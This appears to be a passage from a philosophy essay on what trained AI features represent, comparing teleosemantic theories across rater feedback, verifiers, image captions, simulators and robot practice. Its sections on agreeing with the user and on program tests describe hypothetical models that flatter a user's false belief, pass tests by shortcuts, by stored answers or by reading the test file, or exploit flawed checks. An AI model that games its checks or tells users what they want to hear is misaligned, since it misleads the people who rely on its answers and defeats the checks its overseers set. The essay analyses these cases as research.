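| Look up all 20 | 100 | 80 |

The 80 questions on which popular belief is true do not favour either feature, because both give the same answer. If the raters rely on memory, they reward the popular answer whenever the features differ, even though they want to reward accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* then seems to be right about what the fine-tuned model represents. Even Neander's theory gives this result, because popular belief helped produce the text on which the feature depends, and following popular belief earned the reward.

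If the raters look up 15 of the answers, the specialist feature does better. The raindrop question may still be one of the five on which it loses, but it survives because specialists usually write what is true and the raters usually find this out. The feature's function is then plausibly to carry information about the facts, and a model that outputs "teardrop" has made a mistake despite the high rating. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument works here because the raters checked answers before rating them. Instructions to reward accuracy would not be enough.

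The raters' conclusions match the rewards on all 100 questions, while the facts match the rewards on only 95. A consumer-based theory that treats a high rating as success therefore seems to make the conclusions the content, just as it made the next word the content for the output layer. Neander's theory excludes the conclusions because the raters reach them after reading the answer, so they do not cause the state behind it. The two branches of teleosemantics disagreed about the next word for the same reason.

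To match the raters on all 100 questions, a feature would have to follow popular belief on exactly five of the 20 questions where that belief is false. Whether the model could learn to do this depends on what sets those five apart. If the raters look up questions about medicine but not questions about the weather, the topic shows how they will judge, and training can produce a model that follows specialists on medicine and popular belief on the weather. If the five questions are instead scattered at random, nothing in their wording distinguishes them, and training cannot select a feature for responding to a difference that is absent from the model's input. Similarly, natural selection could not make the frog's signal mean "uninfected food" when infected flies look like healthy ones.

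Raters' random mistakes therefore pose little threat to a feature's function of tracking the facts. Systematic mistakes are more serious, especially if they also appear in the pre-training text, because the model then already has features that reproduce them. A feature may also track something for which people have no word. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model might track whatever matters for reward or prediction without dividing up the world as we do. One example would be a feature that tracked specialist opinion, but only on subjects that raters tend to look up.

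### Agreeing with the user

In the raindrop case, the model had to anticipate what people in general believe. In a conversation, the user often says what they believe, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Suppose someone writes, "I've always thought raindrops were teardrop-shaped. What shape are they?", and then rates the answer. The message indicates which answer will please the rater, even if everyone else knows the true shape.

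Here, training could easily give a feature the function of tracking the user's opinion. The opinion causes the message, the message activates the feature, and agreeing with the opinion earns the reward. Neander's theory and a theory based on the success of the answer both imply that such a feature represents what the user believes.

The rest of the model may still carry information about the real shape of raindrops. The network might keep its specialist feature and add another for the user's opinion, which overrides the first when the two conflict. Researchers could test this simply by asking the question three times, once with no opinion and once with each of the two opinions. If the model says "round" when the user offers no view and "teardrop" only to the user who expects it, information about the real shape is probably still available. Researchers could then check whether the specialist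 feature is also active when the model gives the flattering answer.

If it is, that feature has represented the raindrops correctly, and later layers have produced a false answer anyway. Neander describes a similar case, in which a toad perceives a cardboard strip accurately but catches no food. A model that gives each user a different answer, and has no stable answer to a neutral question, would be a better example of fine-tuning replacing facts with beliefs.

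### Proof checkers and program tests

Developers can also reward a model using a verifier instead of people's preferences. A verifier is a procedure that checks an answer, for instance by running a program or going through a proof line by line. The reward doesn't depend on anyone liking the answer or agreeing with it, so there is no rater's belief for a feature to track. But a wrong answer can sometimes pass the check, and training then rewards it too.

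Suppose developers ask a model to write a program that recognises leap years. In the present calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year ending in 00 must be divisible by 400. The tests use the years 2000, 2023 and 2024. A correct program passes them, but so does a program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4, which is wrong three times in every 400 years. A program that stores the three expected answers also passes. Training on these tests therefore does not favour features that track the calendar's full rule over features that track the shortcut or the expected answers.

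Now suppose that the developers pick 100 years at random from the 400-year cycle for each round of training and keep them hidden from the model. The shortcut goes wrong on at least one of them in about 53 per cent of rounds:

1 − (397/400)^100 ≈ 0.53

Stored answers almost always fail. Only a program that follows the full rule passes every time, and it passes because it is right about the calendar. The same features may therefore have the function of both getting the calendar right and passing the tests, much as the antelopes' haemoglobin was selected both for taking up oxygen and for the benefits that followed. Schulte's argument about size constancy has the same structure. The tests vary from one success to the next, as the toad's retinal images do, but the successes have the full rule in common.

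Hiding the tests matters as much as varying them. If the model can open the test file, it can write programs to fit the years it finds there. Those programs will all pass, and training will select features that help the model find and copy expected answers. The tests may also contain an error, such as an entry that makes 1900 a leap year. This has the same effect as a mistake that all the raters share, and a model can learn to reproduce the error if it occurs often enough.

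A wrong answer is less likely to pass a proof checker. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the checker confirms that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the checker works, any argument that passes is a proof of the formal statement. Features that help the model find valid steps can therefore have the function of tracking validity, even if the check never varies.

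A gap remains between the formal statement and what the mathematician wanted to know. Someone who translates a problem carelessly might include two assumptions that contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. A model could then earn its reward by spotting the contradiction, without addressing the problem. If many of the training problems contained this flaw, training would give some features the function of detecting it.

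Calendars and proofs are unusual because a computer can check them without observing anything outside itself. To reward a model for being right about the weather, the walkers' company would need an instrument, such as a rain gauge on each path. It could then ask the model which paths had rain yesterday according to the local reports, and reward the answers that agree with the gauges. A model would no longer be rewarded for repeating a popular mistake about the weather.

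A rain gauge can give a false reading, for example when a lawn sprinkler fills it. If the sprinkler runs every Tuesday and the reports are dated, the model gets more reward by saying that the gauge filled on Tuesdays. Training can then select a feature for tracking when the gauge fills, whatever fills it. If the sprinkler instead runs at random and nobody writes about it, the model has no information about when it runs. The reports can still indicate whether it rained, so a feature that improves the model's answers about the gauge will do so by tracking rain.

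## Models trained on images and robots trained by acting

A rain gauge lets the weather affect a language model's training without a writer in between, but the model's input is still text. Developers can also train a model on pictures or let it control a robot. On a teleosemantic theory, whether a model with a camera represents the things in front of the camera depends on why training kept the model's features.

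We can compare different kinds of training using a hypothetical feature that becomes active when a cup is between the open jaws of a robot's gripper. The causal chain runs from the cup to the light it reflects, then to the pixels of a digital image, and then to the network's activations. The pixels take the place that tokens have in a language model.

### Pictures and captions

A vision-language model processes both images and text. In one training method that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, developers collect pictures with captions and train a network to match each picture to its caption. The network turns every picture and caption into a vector, and related pictures and captions end up with nearby vectors. A picture of a gripper around a cup should be near "a robot picks up a cup" and far from "a dog on a beach". The cup feature helps the network make these matches, so training strengthens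 it.

Once we fix the picture and the caption, it makes no difference to the update whether there was ever a cup:

Pr(update | old weights, picture, caption, cup) = Pr(update | old weights, picture, caption, no cup)

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP, a model trained on images and text, is unlikely to have states about the world, because nothing in its training could give those states a function involving the world.

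But a similar equation held for weather reports, and Neander's theory could still reach the rain as a common cause of the words. Whether a cup can be a common cause of the picture and its caption depends on who wrote the caption. Suppose the photographer stood beside the robot and described what was there. The cup caused the pixels through the camera and the caption through the photographer's eyes, so it explains why the picture and caption match.

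Now suppose that the developers paid someone in an office to describe the photographs. This person saw only the pictures, so

Pr(caption | picture, cup) = Pr(caption | picture)

The picture is now the nearest common cause. The cup is a more distant cause that explains why the picture looks as it does, just as rain explains why the toad's worm came to the surface. On Neander's theory, the feature would represent something like "a picture of a cup in a gripper". Two identical collections of pictures and captions could therefore produce identical networks whose features differ in content.

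On Schulte's theory, what the model represents depends on what its successes in training had in common. The pictures show cups from many angles, so no single arrangement of pixels was present every time. If the collection also includes drawings and computer graphics with captions that mention cups, some successes involved no real cup. The real cup then fails the Breadth Requirement, and the best remaining candidate is that the picture shows a cup. If the collection contains only photographs, the model could represent the cup itself on his theory.

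On Millikan's theory, the consumer is the part of the network that compares pictures with captions. It succeeds if the matching caption mentions a cup, regardless of what was in front of the camera. So the feature means roughly that this picture's caption mentions a cup.

### A recording of everything a person senses

Captioned pictures may be too poor a record of the world. In the first version of their article, from 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière considered the richest record they could think of, made by an imaginary device called the sensorigraph. It records everything a person senses and every movement the person makes over a lifetime. They then imagined training a network, the S-model, to predict the next part of a recording from what came before. The S-model could eventually continue anyone's recording so well that nobody could tell the continuation from a real recording.

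When the wearer picks up a cup, the recording contains the sight of the cup, the signals to the hand and the pressure on the fingertips. A cup feature would help the S-model predict the pressure.

Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that such a model would connect words with sights, sounds and movements, which they call sensorimotor grounding. But these connections are between representations inside the network, so they do not amount to referential grounding, which connects a representation with the thing it is about. Cojocariu, who argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved, agrees that only referential grounding is relevant to it. Like a language model, the S-model is trained to predict the next item in a record of other people's interactions with the world.

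They admit that the recordings seem "closer to the world" than text does, and treat this as a difference of degree in how much information the data contain. More information does not by itself change a feature's function. A film studio's fabricated recordings of cups that never existed would produce the same updates as genuine recordings if the two matched exactly, as in the case of the newspaper typed at random.

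On Millikan's theory, the cup feature is about the recording, even when the recording is genuine. The part of the S-model that makes the prediction needs only the right next item, so the feature means that pressure on the fingertips is about to appear in the recording.

Neander's theory gives a different result for genuine recordings. The cup causes the image by reflecting light and the pressure by resisting the fingers, so it affects the recording by two separate routes, with nobody's report in between. This is better evidence for a function of tracking the cup than most weather reports provide for a function of tracking rain. The advantage comes from having separate routes, so a sharper camera would not increase it, even though it would add a great deal of data.

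The thought experiment is also hard to reconcile with Coelho Mollo and Millière's more tentative claim that predicting the moves of a board game can give a network states about the board. They could reply that board games have strict rules and kitchens do not. But the way a cup resists the fingers is about as regular as anything in Othello, so if prediction is sometimes enough to give a network states about the world, at least some of the S-model's features seem to be good candidates for such states.

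### Rewards in a simulated world

A model trained on existing captions or recordings cannot affect the things they show, whereas an agent in a simulator can act on the objects around it. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues with an agent in a three-dimensional virtual world. The agent first explored, and when it fixed its view on an object, it received the object's name, as in "This is a dax". The researchers then moved everything to random places, gave instructions such as "pick up a dax", and rewarded the agent for carrying them out.

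Suppose an agent learns to pick up cups in this way. The simulator stores numbers for each cup's position, shape and weight. One part of the program uses them to calculate the image that the agent receives, and another uses them to calculate whether closing the gripper lifts anything. The reward depends on the second calculation, so the stored cup matters even after we fix the image and the action:

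Pr(reward | image, close, cup stored there) > Pr(reward | image, close, no cup stored there)

The robot's reward depends on the cup stored in the program, just as the toad's chance of a meal depended on the worm. If a bug made the program draw a cup where it had stored none, closing the gripper there would earn no reward.

Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent in the experiment achieved referential grounding, with a function that involves the world "relative to the virtual world". The distal object is then whatever the simulator stores. On Neander's theory, the cup feature represents a simulated object of a certain shape between the jaws. On Schulte's theory, it represents the same thing if the views varied enough. On Millikan's theory, the feature means that closing the jaws will lift a simulated object that is there.

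It is less clear what the feature represents when developers load the finished network into a real robot and never adjust it again. The feature becomes active at a real cup, and the robot picks the cup up, as people want it to. But no real cup helped to shape the feature, and if it represents only simulated cups, it misrepresents every real cup that the robot picks up.

One could avoid this by making the content more abstract. "Something narrower than the gap is between the jaws" might be true of either physical objects or numbers in a computer's memory, as a position in Othello can be. This is most plausible for spatial relations and less so for weight, because a stored number that stands for 300 grams does not weigh 300 grams. One could also appeal to the developers, who built the simulator to stand in for real kitchens, but then the feature's content depends on what they had in mind.

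Real cups can also enter the history later, when the developers choose among trained networks. Suppose they train ten networks in simulation, test each one 50 times on a real robot, and keep the one that lifts the most cups. This is selection in a population in a more ordinary sense than gradient descent is, but it gives the cup feature a new function only if the feature explains why the chosen network did better. If all ten networks had the same feature and differed only in how hard they gripped, there was selection *of* the cup feature but not selection *for* it.

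Some simulators do not store cups. *World-Env* (2025) describes training robot models inside a learned world model, a network trained to predict what follows from an action. Such a network need not contain a list of objects from which it calculates both an image and an outcome. If developers also judge success from the predicted images, cups can affect the reward only through pictures, and the robot model is in much the same position as one trained on captions.

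### A robot that practises

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. In a 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière name Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series from the company Physical Intelligence as systems whose training joins perception, action and success. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trained one of the π models to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor.

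The robot in the 2025 experiments has two arms with grippers and three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist. Its training has several stages:

1. Developers pre-train the model on images and text from the web and on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several types of robot.
2. They fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
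3. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes control to correct a mistake.
4. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain before success.
5. Developers train the model again on all the data for the task, with a mark on each action that says whether it turned out well. When the robot works, it always receives the positive mark.

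The fine-tuning on demonstrations trains the model to imitate. Suppose an operator closes the gripper on a cup. Training makes the model more likely to do the same when it receives the same images. The recorded action is the training target, as the next word is for a language model. Once that action is fixed, the cup makes no further difference to the update. If the operator tends to close the gripper slightly too early, a feature that becomes active slightly too early gives a lower loss than one that becomes active at the right time, even if a robot that relied on it would knock cups over.

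If operators act on what they see, the cup may still cause both the images and the operator's action, so on Neander's theory the feature can represent the cup. On Millikan's theory, the part of the model that produces movements succeeds by matching the operator, and the feature means that the operator closes the jaws here. This would change somewhat if developers discarded every demonstration in which the cup fell, because what happened to the cup would then affect which actions the model copies.

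Practice gives the cup a larger role. In the scheme that Amin and colleagues use, every step costs 1 point, success costs nothing more, and failure brings a large penalty. For an attempt that is going to succeed, the value V of a situation is therefore minus the number of steps left. To judge an action, they compare what followed with what the value function predicted:

advantage = points over the next stretch + V afterwards − V before

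Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot is about to close its gripper and the value function predicts 400 more steps. After 100 steps the cup is in the jaws and 250 steps remain, so the advantage is −100 − 250 + 400 = 50. If the cup had slipped and left 600 steps to go, the advantage would have been −100 − 600 + 400 = −300. The action is marked positive only if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task. The same movement after the same image can therefore earn either mark, depending on what the cup did:

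Pr(positive mark | image, close, cup) > Pr(positive mark | image, close, no cup)

The mark now stands between the cup and the weights, as the recorded action did in imitation, but some signal always has to bring the outcome back to the system that learns. The important difference is that the mark depends on how the cup responded to the robot's own movement, while the operator's recorded action would be the same whatever the robot did.

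The clearest evidence that outcomes changed the model comes from a T-shirt-folding task. From one starting position, the robot trained on demonstrations often folded the shirt incorrectly, for instance with the collar facing down. Amin and colleagues then ran two rounds of practice with 600 attempts in each, and the final model succeeded 97 per cent of the time. They added no corrections or further demonstrations, so the improvement must have come from what happened to the shirt in the robot's own attempts. The experiment does not show which features changed, so anyone who wanted to credit a feature with a new function would have to compare the network before and after practice.

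Two details make this training less like natural selection than the result suggests. First, the model learns bad actions as well as good ones, because it has to reproduce the bad ones when the mark is negative. Second, each round starts from the pre-trained network rather than the previous round's model, so the finished model learns from grasps that earlier versions made. The training therefore fits poorly with a theory that requires the successful feature itself to persist, and better with Shea's condition, which requires only feedback from earlier outputs.

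The labels for success still come from people, who score each attempt on several measures of quality. Other developers automate this step. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that compares two observations with the stated goal and calculates how much progress the robot has made and whether it has finished. With this method, success rates on four tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts.

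Such a network saves labour, but it classifies the outcome from images. A gripper that stops between the camera and a cup may look as if it is holding the cup. If the network often makes this mistake, training rewards features that help the robot produce the right image, whether or not it has lifted anything. A weighing scale under the cup would make the reward also depend on the cup in a way that doesn't go through the camera.

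If the judge is reliable, the theories disagree about the robot's feature much as they do about the toad's T5(2) cells. A cup that is glued down looks like any other, so on Neander's theory the feature's activation is correct. On Millikan's theory the activation is an error, because closing the jaws will not lift the cup. The table applies the three theories to each kind of training, assuming that views and lighting varied.

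| Training | Neander | Schulte | Millikan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures with captions | A cup, if the caption's writer saw it; otherwise a picture of one | A cup, if all the pictures were photographs; otherwise a picture of one | The caption mentions a cup |
| Predicting sensorigraph recordings | A cup within reach | The same | The recording will show pressure |
| Reward in a simulator | A simulated cup shape between the jaws | The same | A simulated object that closing will lift |
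| Copying an operator | A cup shape between the jaws | The same | The operator closes the jaws here |
| Reward for lifting real cups | A cup shape between the jaws | The same | An object that closing will lift |

### Moving the lamp and the camera

Suppose a single lamp hangs over the robot's table and never moves. Whenever a shiny cup is between the jaws, a bright spot appears at the same place in the wrist camera's image. The cup and the spot were both present at every successful grasp, so a feature that tracked the spot would have received as many positive marks as one that tracked the cup's shape.

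On Schulte's theory, the content is then the bright spot, because it is a single property that is present in every success and is nearer to the network than the cup. Neander's rule would still trace the feature back to the cup. But if the feature responds to the spot, the cup activates it by being shiny and not by having a certain shape, so the content would be something like "a shiny thing between the jaws". Millikan's answer stays the same, because bright spots have never helped a gripper lift anything.

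If the developers move the lamp to one of 20 positions at random before each attempt, the spot appears in its old place on only about one attempt in 20. A feature that followed the spot would lead the robot to miss most of the cups, and practice would reduce that feature's influence. Varied lighting changes both which feature training favours and what Schulte's theory implies about it. It removes a cue that was reliable only because the surroundings were unusually uniform, as they were for the burrow toads.

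Varying the viewpoint is difficult with a wrist camera because it moves with the gripper, so a cup between the jaws appears in much the same part of the image however the arm moves. A pair of edges in the middle of that image might accompany every success, whatever the lighting. Balthazar used this kind of simple proximal property against Schulte. The camera between the arms sees cups at different distances and angles, so a feature that also had to work from its images would be a better candidate for representing the cup. Developers could add more variation by changing how they mount the wrist cameras or by using cups of different widths.

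They could also put flat photographs of cups on the table. These might produce the same pair of edges, but closing the jaws on them lifts nothing. Training would then favour a feature that used another cue, perhaps a difference between two cameras' views. The photographs would add little to imitation training if the operators never reached for them, but a robot that learns by practising could try to pick them up and fail.

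### Are cameras and bodies necessary or sufficient?

Coelho Mollo and Millière maintain that language models can have states about the world without multimodality (the use of several kinds of input, such as text and images) or embodiment, and that neither is sufficient. Their best example of a body that makes no difference is SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model breaks an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps like "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", and separate software moves the robot. Nobody adjusts the language model according to whether the apple arrives, so its features have the same training history as before it was connected to the robot.

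They also consider whether the prompt could give SayCan's language model a temporary function. The prompt asks for goals, and people satisfy a goal by changing the world, whereas a description is correct if it already matches the world. The prompt therefore sets no standard of factual accuracy. They leave open whether goals might bring a more complicated standard of their own.

If functions come from training, SayCan shows that a body is not sufficient. Someone who thinks deployment also gives systems functions would disagree, since people use the system to fetch real apples and the language model helps it do so. The claim about images needs more qualification. Training on pixels alone doesn't give a feature the function of responding to cups, but on Neander's theory, training a model to match photographs with captions sometimes can, if the captions come from people who saw the cups.

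The claim that neither training on images nor training by acting is necessary also holds, at least for contents about the world in general. Training on checked answers could give a text-only model features that carry information about the shape of raindrops. A model without a body could learn from outcomes by reading descriptions of planned grasps, predicting which would succeed, and being rewarded when a separate robot's attempts confirmed its predictions.

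The gripper feature is more demanding because it concerns a particular place at the present moment. A model cannot track whether a cup is between these jaws now, no matter how much it has read about cups, unless something connected with the jaws affects its input. Text could provide that connection. If a touch sensor printed the word "contact" whenever the jaws met resistance, a model that received only text could learn when to lift, and its reward would depend on whether a cup was there.
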